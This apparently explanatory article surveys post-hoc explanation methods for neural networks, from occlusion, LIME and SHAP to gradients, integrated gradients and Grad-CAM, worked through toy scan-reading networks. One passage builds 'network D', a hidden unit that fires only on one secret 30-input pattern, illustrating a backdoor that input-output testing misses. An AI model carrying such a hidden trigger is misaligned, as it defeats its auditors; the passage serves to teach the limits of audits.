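# Post-hoc explanations of neural networks that read the model's internals, and when they are needed

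## What does it mean to explain a trained model from outside or from inside?

A post-hoc explanation of a neural network is an account of the network's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the network. People want such explanations because nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers, sometimes billions of them, that determine what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

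An input-output explanation uses only the model's inputs and outputs. An internals-based explanation also uses the learned weights, the values inside hidden layers, or gradients. For example, a doctor might suspect that a network that reads medical scans is responding to a hospital's marker in the corner of the image instead of the disease. The doctor can test this from outside by covering the marker and running the scan again. Someone who has the network's files can also try to trace the marker's influence from inside, through the hidden layers.

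### A network as a function

A neural network computes a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns an output y, such as a score for "diseased". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write the steps from x to y as a chain. Layer 0 is the input, each later layer applies its own function to the previous layer's values, and the last layer's values are the output.

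That chain contains two kinds of numbers. Training sets the parameters, or weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the values that the hidden units take when the model processes a particular input, so they change from scan to scan. People often use the term "hidden parameters" loosely for both, which causes problems because an investigator may have one without the other.

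A typical hidden unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple bend called ReLU (rectified linear unit), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one such unit:

h = ReLU(2·x1 − x2), y = 3·h

The weights are 2, −1 and 3. On the input (1,1), the activation h is 1 and the output is 3. On (0,1), the weighted sum is −1, which the activation function turns into 0, so h and the output are both 0.

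The gradient of the output with respect to the input lists, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. At (1,1) the unit is on, the network behaves like 6·x1 − 3·x2, and the gradient is (6, −3). At (0,1) the unit is off and the gradient is (0, 0). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the gradient a deep network's natural counterpart to the coefficients of a linear model. Software computes it by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and multiplies the slopes of the successive steps (3 × 2 gives the 6 above). Backpropagation can also compute gradients with respect to other quantities, such as the weights, as in training, or a hidden activation, for which the gradient in this example is 3.

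### Made afterwards or built in, for one output or for all

An alternative to post-hoc explanation is to restrict the learning algorithm to models that people can read, such as short decision trees or linear formulas with few terms. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this interpretability by design. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that often only part of such a model is readable. In some older language networks, for example, attention weights show how much each intermediate value counts, but an unreadable component has already mixed the words together to produce those values, so the weights may not show which words mattered.

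Whether work on internals counts as post-hoc is disputed. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the inspection of hidden layers as post-hoc. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover a network's internal procedure, in a third category of its own, because post-hoc methods may produce stories that merely happen to fit the behaviour on some of the data. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the quality of an explanation rather than when it is made. Judged by timing, a procedure recovered from a trained network is as post-hoc as a heatmap.

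An explanation is faithful if it matches what determined the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Madsen and colleagues treat faithfulness as the central dispute between the two camps, because a convincing but false explanation gives people unfounded confidence. An explanation that reads the internals is not automatically faithful. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* notes that some tools for reading activations work on an approximate reconstruction of them, which contains errors.

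Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular scan got a high score, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. Many local explanations are attributions, which score how much each input feature or internal component contributed to the output. A local explanation may be right about one scan but not apply to the next. Global methods that work from inputs and outputs mostly describe average behaviour over a dataset, according to *Methods Overview*, and an average can completely hide a rare exception.

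### What the investigator can reach

With black-box access, an investigator can only query a model and record its outputs. With white-box access, the investigator can also inspect and alter its internals. Grey-box access is anything in between. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took these terms from security and software testing and added two of their own. With "de facto white-box" access, an investigator can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as training data, source code and documentation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations rely on black-box access.

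The table gives the least access that each broad family of methods requires.

| Family of methods | What the investigator does | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbation | Changes inputs and records the resulting labels or text | Black-box |
| Input perturbation with scores | Also records how probable the model made each output | Black-box or grey-box, depending on the author |
| Input gradients | Computes the slope of the output in each input feature | White-box |
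| Reading activations | Records hidden values and looks for properties in them | Grey-box, where it includes activations |
| Intervening on activations | Replaces hidden values and records the new output | White-box, or de facto white-box |
| Reading weights | Inspects the parameters themselves | White-box |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | Searches for the examples behind a behaviour | Outside-the-box, often with gradients as well |

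Two tools for reading a network's activations are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations using a few features from a large set, so that people can label each feature. The best-known intervention is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value from another run to see whether the output changes.

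Papers differ on where to draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count access to logits, the raw scores a language model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, as grey-box. *ICX360* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for explaining language models, counts access to the same scores as black-box, but calls it "dark-grey-box" to distinguish it from seeing text alone. Charnock and colleagues also treat further training on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues allow it only at the white-box levels. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box, a distinction that is important for explanation.

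*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" differently from all of these. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model and has the model's logs, prompts and records of tool use, but none of its internals. So "the auditors had grey-box access" tells readers very little without a list of what the auditors could access.

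### Correlation, dependence and computation

In the scan reader example, let x1 be 1 when the scan shows a sign of the disease and 0 when it does not, and let x2 be 1 when the scan carries the hospital's marker and 0 when it does not. In the data, half the scans have both the sign and the marker, and half have neither. Suppose the network's output is x1.

In these data the output correlates perfectly with the marker, averaging 1 on scans that have it and 0 on scans that don't. If we instead set the marker by hand and let x1 vary as it does in the data, the average output is 1/2 with or without the marker, because the function doesn't use x2. In the notation of causal inference, E[y | x2 = 1] = 1 but E[y | do(x2 = 1)] = 1/2. The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that somebody sets the value on purpose rather than just observing it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing,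 Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses almost the same case to argue that the second quantity is the right one for judging how relevant an input is to a model.

A hospital's marker can have a large effect on the algorithm's diagnosis even though it has no effect on the disease. The question here is how the numbers plugged into the algorithm affect its output, and they cause that output regardless of what causes what in the hospital.

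Setting inputs creates cases that the data never contained, such as a scan with the disease sign and no marker. The network has a definite output for that scan, but the collected data doesn't show it, so somebody has to run the model on the new input.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same split on real records. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. Attributions based on setting the inputs assigned body mass index no importance, while those based on observed correlations assigned it some because it is correlated with features in the model.

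Chen and colleagues give each approach a case where it works better, so they do not regard the first result as simply an error. A loan applicant needs to know which changes would move the bank's model. When hypothetical applicants reset their top-ranked features to average values, the predicted odds of default fell far more with the ranking based on interventions than with the one based on correlations. For a biologist searching for genes that drive a response to a drug, the particular model is incidental. In a simulation where 40 genes out of 1,000 produced the response, the correlation-based ranking recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model tended to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that when the model is the thing to explain, how its output depends on its inputs is usually what matters.

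Dependence still leaves open how the network gets from input to output. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of small networks that makes the point:

f = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )

g = ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

On the input (3,1), the first hidden unit has the value 3 in f and 2 in g, but both networks output 1. They agree on every input, because their inner sums differ only when x1 is below 1, and there the outer ReLU turns both results into 0. Networks that agree on every input are functionally equivalent. Although f and g carry out different steps, you can't distinguish them by changing the inputs and observing the outputs.

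Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. This requirement is sensible for dividing credit among inputs, because the credit concerns what the output depends on. It would make no sense for a description of the steps a network takes, because two networks can compute the same function through different steps.

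### Why a gradient is not a mechanism

The gradient is hard to classify as an outside or inside explanation. Software needs the weights and the on/off state of each hidden unit to compute it, but the result depends only on the function the network computes. At (3,1), for example, f and g both have gradient (1, −1), and their gradients must agree wherever they exist because f and g are the same function.

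An outsider could approximate a gradient if the inputs are numerical and the output score is precise. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes a gradient as the result of changing an input and measuring the effect, in the limit where the change becomes infinitely small. A black-box user can therefore change each feature slightly and record the difference in the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so this takes about that many queries, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass. For images, then, the main benefit of white-box access is speed. Words, however, cannot be changed slightly. For text, the gradient is taken with respect to the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model, and a black-box user cannot change those numbers.

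This is probably why surveys classify gradient methods differently. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call one popular gradient method model-agnostic because it applies to any network, whatever its components. *Methods Overview* reserves "model-agnostic" for methods that ignore what is inside the model, and lists gradient-based heatmaps among techniques specific to neural networks. The classifications differ because the first is based on what the method describes and the second on what it needs from the model. Cirillo and colleagues still acknowledge a limit of such methods, which use the network's gradients but don't examine the activations of its components.

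Gradients with respect to hidden values, unlike input gradients, carry information about how the network is built. The one-unit network above, y = 3·ReLU(2·x1 − x2), computes the same function as y = 6·ReLU(x1 − x2/2), so their input gradients match. But the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden unit is 3 in the first network and 6 in the second.

Reading a model's hidden values may not explain its mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a probe may detect a feature without showing the computation that uses it. The difference between correlation and dependence therefore also applies inside the model. Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusals as an example. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, the refusal is readable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily produce it. To test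 whether it does, an investigator has to change the activations and see whether refusals change too. A positive result shows that this intervention had an effect under the conditions tested, but it doesn't establish the mechanism of refusal. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the internals and supports its causal claims by intervening.

### Four small networks

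We can apply these distinctions to the scan data and four networks small enough to check by hand. The data contain equal numbers of (0,0) and (1,1), for which the correct answers are 0 and 1 respectively. The disease sign x1 is a proper ground for the answer. The marker x2 is a spurious feature because it matches the correct answer in the data but is not a proper ground for it.

| Network | Formula | Output on (0,0) | Output on (1,1) |
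|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x1) | 0 | 1 |
| B | ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 |
| C | ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

A uses the disease sign and B uses the marker. C has two hidden units, and the marker feeds into both. All three give the correct answer on every scan in the data, so their outputs on those scans are identical.

Network D is A with one more hidden unit and 30 more inputs, each of them a yes/no value. Fix one exact pattern of 30 values, and let m be the number of the new inputs that match it. Then

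D = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(m − 29)

The second term is 1 only when all 30 inputs match, and a healthy scan then gets the answer for a diseased one. If any input differs, m is at most 29 and the term is 0. Counting matches takes only weights of 1 and −1 and a constant, so the second term is an ordinary unit of the kind described earlier. There are 2^30 possible patterns, a little over a billion, and no scan in the data has the matching one, so D gives the same outputs as A on all of those scans.

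## What can be learned from inputs and outputs alone?

Networks A and B agree on every scan in the data, but one new query is enough to tell them apart. On (1,0), a scan with the disease sign but no marker, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

Input-output methods are systematic ways to choose such queries and summarise the results. According to *Methods Overview*, they all work by sampling some data, changing it, getting the model's predictions for the changed data and aggregating them. This works on a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a competitor's product, as long as the owner allows queries.

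The results also describe what the system actually does. Partly for this reason, Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should have at least black-box access. An output definitely came from the system under audit, while they consider evidence from other kinds of access less conclusive. Auditors can repeat the same tests after the company retrains the model, and they can try situations that haven't come up yet. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries don't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations of this kind, as Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*.

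### Covering parts of the input

The simplest method is occlusion, which is what the doctor did by covering the marker and running the scan again. Occlusion scores a feature by replacing it with a baseline value, such as 0 or a grey patch, and subtracting the new output from f(x). At (1,1), with a baseline of 0, the scores for the sign and the marker are (1, 0) in network A and (0, 1) in network B.

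Occlusion fails when features are redundant. Suppose a network outputs 1 if the sign or the marker is present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, covering only one leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0, even though together they account for the whole output. To avoid this, an investigator has to cover features in combination.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) does so at random. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* The investigator first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. The software makes thousands of variants with random parts switched off and records the model's score for each. It then weights every variant by its closeness to the original, using

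weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the variant and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, it picks a small number of parts, perhaps ten, and fits a linear formula to the scores by minimising the weighted squared error. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. With 5,000 variants, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network of the time.

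Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts not used in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem, but LIME found it using only queries to the classifier.

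LIME can only explain an output with a linear formula over parts of the input, such as patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro", which no list of patches can explain. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear formula will fit, although the investigator can measure the misfit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting LIME introduces several sources of uncertainty, which users tend not to see in the finished explanation.

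### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a model, treat the features as the team and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. Now reveal the features one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in v when its turn comes:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

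The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. d is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. In the either-or network, with unknown features set to 0, whichever feature comes first changes the output from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 0.5, whereas occlusion gives each 0.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built a family of methods called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this rule. They showed that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties at once. First, the scores and a base value add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets a score of 0. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other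 features, its score doesn't fall. LIME's usual weights can violate the first or third property.

Exact calculation is difficult because there are so many sets of features. Twenty features have 2^20 sets, or about a million, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard exact calculation as generally infeasible with more than twenty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a method that is both exact and fast on every model.

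Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimate for arbitrary models, fits a weighted linear formula as LIME does, but with different weights. A set of k features out of d gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d,k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d,k) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets 1/4 and a set of two gets 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which in practice means that the formula must match v exactly on those two. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting on all the sets gives the exact Shapley values. Fitting on a sample of them gives an estimate.

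### Filling in what is hidden

The definition of v(S) is still incomplete, because a network can't run with some of its inputs missing. There are two main ways to fill them in. Conditional filling-in takes values only from records that match the known features and averages the output over them. Independent filling-in, also called marginal or interventional, draws values from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are.

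The table gives v for networks A and B at (1,1).

| Known features | Conditional: A and B | Independent: A | Independent: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sign only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Marker only | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional column, the software fills in the sign as 1 once the marker is known, because every scan with the marker also has the sign. Both networks then output 1. Whichever feature comes first raises v from 1/2 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.25, 0.25) for both A and B.

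When the sign is filled in independently, it is 1 half the time and 0 half the time, even if the marker is known. A's output is then 1 or 0 and averages 1/2, so revealing the marker adds nothing to v. Revealing the sign raises v by 1/2, whether it is revealed before or after the marker. A therefore gets (0.5, 0) and, by the same steps, B gets (0, 0.5).

The conditional calculation ran the networks only on (0,0) and (1,1), where they agree. It fails because it relies on a correlation in the data, and an investigator with the same black-box access can fix this by querying (0,1) and (1,0). The calculation can also fail when the correlation is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a version in which the second feature matches the first only with some probability. If that probability is 0.9, conditional filling-in gives (0.3, 0.2) for A, so the unused marker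 still gets two fifths of the credit, whereas independent filling-in still gives it 0.

A result in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) is weaker evidence against intervening on inputs than it seems. After training a network, they added a bright corner pixel to some test images, so that the pixel went with the label although the network had never learned to use it. Several explanation methods, from a set that included occlusion and LIME, then shifted credit towards the pixel. But an occlusion score is nonzero only if covering part of the image changes the output, so if occlusion credits the pixel, the network most likely did respond to it, by accident.

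A feature can also get a score of 0 even though the model uses it. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature's contributions can cancel when the Shapley formula averages them. Suppose two independent yes/no features are each present half the time, and the output is 3 on (0,0), 1 on (1,1) and 0 otherwise. At (1,1), revealing the second feature before the first lowers the expected output v from 1 to 1/2, and revealing it after the first raises v from 1/2 to 1. These changes average to 0, which is the second feature's Shapley value.

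### The price of unreal inputs

A scan with the disease sign and no marker is unusual but possible. In other datasets, mixing features independently produces nonsensical combinations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be unreliable, but they still count towards the explanation.

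Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often independent filling-in gives wrong explanations in a case where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five were close to the opposite value from the rest. A detector learned to spot the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation should give the five highest scores to those five features. Explanations based on independent filling-in failed this test a quarter of the time with very little noise in the data, and two thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional ones failed far less often. This is close to the worst case for independent filling-in, because the detector is trained to react to unnatural combinations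 and independent filling-in creates them.

The dispute goes back to the original SHAP paper, in which Lundberg and Lee defined v conditionally but then assumed independent features to make it easier to compute. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this assumption may give very wrong explanations and developed better estimates of the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues replied that the version Lundberg and Lee had treated as an approximation was the right quantity, and that such improvements made things worse. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed when features are correlated.

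Frye and colleagues see it as an advantage that the conditional version gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on realistic data. This is a problem for A and B, which would get the same explanation even though the hospital wants to know which network it has. The difference matters because the marker could disappear when someone replaces the scanner.

Their better argument concerns discrimination. They compared two networks that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 and that agreed on 98.5% of the data. The second network didn't respond to the entry for sex, so independent filling-in gave sex a score of 0 in that network, whereas the conditional scores were similar for both. If the other entries reveal a person's sex, the second network may treat men and women as unequally as the first, and the score of 0 would be misleading. Chen and colleagues also see a use for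 conditional values here, though they note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find entries that stand in for sex.

As with the loan applicant and the biologist, the right version depends on the question. We might ask how the output changes when we change the entry for sex, or how much information about a person's sex reaches the decision. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, with independent filling-in for explaining the model itself and conditional filling-in for explaining the wider system in which it operates.

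Even for questions about the data, conditional scores are easy to misread. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who ate breakfast against instructions. Glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. After 10 grams of carbohydrate, the formula predicts 89 for a healthy patient and 129 for a diabetic one, so a reading of 127 makes diabetes likely. After 100 grams it predicts 125 and 165, so the breakfast explains the same reading. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative score, which could be misread as meaning that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. The score correctly describes how a good predictor uses the breakfast, but readers need outside knowledge of cause and effect to avoid the wrong medical conclusion.

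Practitioners haven't settled on either version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the independent one. A chart of "SHAP values" could therefore show either, which is why Sarpong and Commey want every paper to name the version it used. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

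### Rules and counterfactuals

Some methods look for features that are enough to keep or change an output, rather than scoring every feature. An anchor is a rule listing feature values that keep the prediction the same however the other features vary, or in practice for a large share of sampled variants, such as 95%. For network A at (1,1), "the sign is present" is an anchor. "The marker is present" also looks like one if the variants all come from the recorded scans, but including (0,1) among them shows that it isn't.

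A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would produce a different output. This change is removing the sign for A and removing the marker for B. *Methods Overview* considers counterfactuals more suitable than LIME or SHAP for justifying a decision, because they report the model's raw predictions, whereas attribution scores involve a further layer of estimation. Anyone with query access can check a counterfactual by running the model on it. But an input may have many counterfactuals, and some are useless to the person concerned, such as one in which a loan applicant is ten years younger.

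### From one output to the whole model

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The investigator shuffles that feature's values across the records, measures the model's average error again, and subtracts the original average error. If we shuffle the marker across the scans, A still makes no errors, but B gets the wrong marker on about half of them, so its error rate rises from 0 to about 1/2.

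Shuffling creates the same impossible records as independent filling-in. One remedy Borgonovo and colleagues propose is to predict each feature from the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, after a transformation that keeps the values in range. The new records then stay close to real ones. In the scan data, however, the sign predicts the marker perfectly, so nothing is left to shuffle and both features would score 0 in both networks. A score of 0 is a fair measure of the marker's unique information, but it doesn't show whether the hospital's network uses the marker.

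A partial dependence plot shows the direction of an effect as well as its size. The investigator sets one feature to the same value in every record, leaves the others alone, averages the outputs and repeats this for other values. For A, the average goes from 0 to 1 as the sign goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1/2 whatever the marker is. A plot can be flat even when the feature affects the output. If a network outputs 1 exactly when two features differ, and each is present half the time, both plots are flat at 1/2. Drawing a separate line for each record shows the effect. Accumulated local effects plots address a different problem, unrealistic inputs, by making only small changes to records that already have nearby values.

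A surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, trained to reproduce a complex model's outputs and then interpreted in its place. On the recorded scans, a tree that uses only the marker reproduces network A's outputs perfectly, so a perfect match on the data doesn't show that the tree uses the same feature as A. Adding (1,0) and (0,1), with A's outputs, to the tree's training set again solves this problem.

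Surrogates can still be useful to people. Galinkin describes an experiment in which participants edited hotel reviews to lower the confidence of BERT, an older language model, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. A linear model trained on BERT's predictions improved their performance, perhaps because it gave them information about words that weren't in the review. Explanations from LIME and a gradient method didn't help.

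### Prompts and stated reasons

With language models, the usual intervention is a controlled edit to the prompt. An evaluator might write two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, submit each one many times and compare the recommendations. Repetition is needed because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test. Here, the test would start from the presumption that the name makes no difference and reject it only if the results would be improbable if it were true. Suppose the model recommends an interview in 60 of 100 runs with one name and 45 of 100 with the other. If the name made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance fewer than 5 times in 100.

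Changing only one thing at a time is harder in text than in a table. Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, which is another unrealistic input, and rewriting the sentence may also change its tone or length. Even swapping a name changes several things at once, because a name can suggest sex, age and ethnicity. The evaluator also needs many different applications, because an effect found in one may not appear in another.

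People can also ask a language model for its reasons. The reply is another output and may not reflect what produced the decision, but it gives an evaluator a hypothesis to test with further queries. If the stated reason for a rejection is too little experience, the evaluator can add five years of experience and resubmit the application. Another rejection would show that the stated reason was at best incomplete. An acceptance would show that experience affected the decision in this case, but the applicant's name could also have affected it.

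## How do the internals help explain a single output?

Networks A and C both output 1 on a scan that has the disease sign and the marker, and covering the marker changes neither output. Internally, A has one hidden unit and ignores the marker, whereas C sends the marker into two hidden units whose effects cancel. Some methods that read the internals show this difference. Others use the internals only to calculate scores for the inputs, and those scores may not show it.

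### Gradients

The simplest method uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input as the explanation. For an image, software usually displays the gradient's magnitude at each pixel as a heatmap, called a saliency map. Computing the gradient requires one forward and one backward pass.

At (1,1), the gradient of A is (1, 0). In C, raising the marker raises both hidden units at the same rate. The output is the first unit minus the second, so the two effects cancel and C's gradient is also (1, 0).

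A gradient describes only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x back to a baseline of 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This violates sensitivity, their requirement that a feature get a nonzero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the two outputs differ. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input value, but here that also gives 0.

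Gradients are also noisy in large networks, as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues point out in *RelP* (2025). SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients over many randomly altered copies of the input.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the problem of flat regions by collecting gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The score for feature i is

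IG(i) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

where F is the network and x' is the baseline. In words, it is the average slope along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature has moved. For s(x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the score is 1.

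Along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), networks A and C both have gradient (1, 0) at every point after the start, so integrated gradients gives both of them the attribution (1, 0).

The exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a limited number of points, so comparing the total with F(x) − F(x') is a useful check on the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires one forward and one backward pass.

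Integrated gradients, unlike plain gradients, also don't depend on the input's units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model designed for Fahrenheit that someone converts to Celsius. The integrated gradients stay the same for the same temperatures, but the plain gradient becomes 1.8 times as large because a degree Celsius is a bigger step than a degree Fahrenheit.

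These properties don't fully determine how to share credit. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because x1 is the smaller value all along the line. Shapley values, with missing features set to 0, give (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The baseline is also a choice. They recommend a black image for object recognition, but a feature that equals its baseline value always scores 0, so black pixels would get no credit even if the network relied on a dark patch.

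The method can find real faults. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. The scores did not reveal the cause, so the researchers inspected the architecture and found that the network did not fully combine information from neighbouring atoms.

Completeness also has a drawback. If a model has only one feature, completeness forces the feature's score to equal F(x) − F(x'), whatever the model does between or around those two points. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline, rises to 3, and is falling again when it reaches 1 at the input. The score is 1, but raising the feature further lowers the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for complete methods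 that also treat separate features separately, including integrated gradients and SHAP. For flexible models such as neural networks, these scores can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the input, or responds to it at all. They also found failures on eight standard datasets. They consider the plain gradient more reliable for tiny changes to a feature, and recommend querying the model many times for larger ones.

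Comparing integrated gradients with SHAP, which only needs to query the model, can help show how much access to the internals adds. In *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a network that diagnoses 20 kinds of fault in a simulated chemical plant. The methods mostly highlighted the same measurements. For one fault in the reactor's cooling water, both highlighted the reactor temperature, the cooling water temperature and the position of the cooling valve. The results differed clearly for four faults, and Gravanis and colleagues thought SHAP might be more informative for these. For the one they examined closely, their evidence was that the measurements SHAP highlighted had moved further from their normal values. That describes the plant's behavior, but the network may have relied on other measurements.

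### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) reads activations as well as gradients. It applies to image networks with convolutional layers, which run the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly it responded in each place. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and calculates

weight of map k = average over all positions of ∂y/∂A_k

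heat at a position = ReLU( sum over k of weight of map k × A_k at that position )

where y is the score for the class and A_k is the k-th feature map. Suppose one detector in the scan reader responds to signs of disease and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to printed text and has a weight of 0.1. Where the first has an activation of 4 and the second 0, the heat is 2. Over the marker, with activations of 0 and 6, the heat is 0.6.

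The result shows which regions activated the detectors that favour the class, but it doesn't show how those detectors work. It is also coarse. If the last convolutional layer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7, each heat value stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The method takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and a backward pass that can stop at the last convolutional layer.

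### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value, called its relevance, and distributes it backwards one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. The basic rule divides the relevance of unit j among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j

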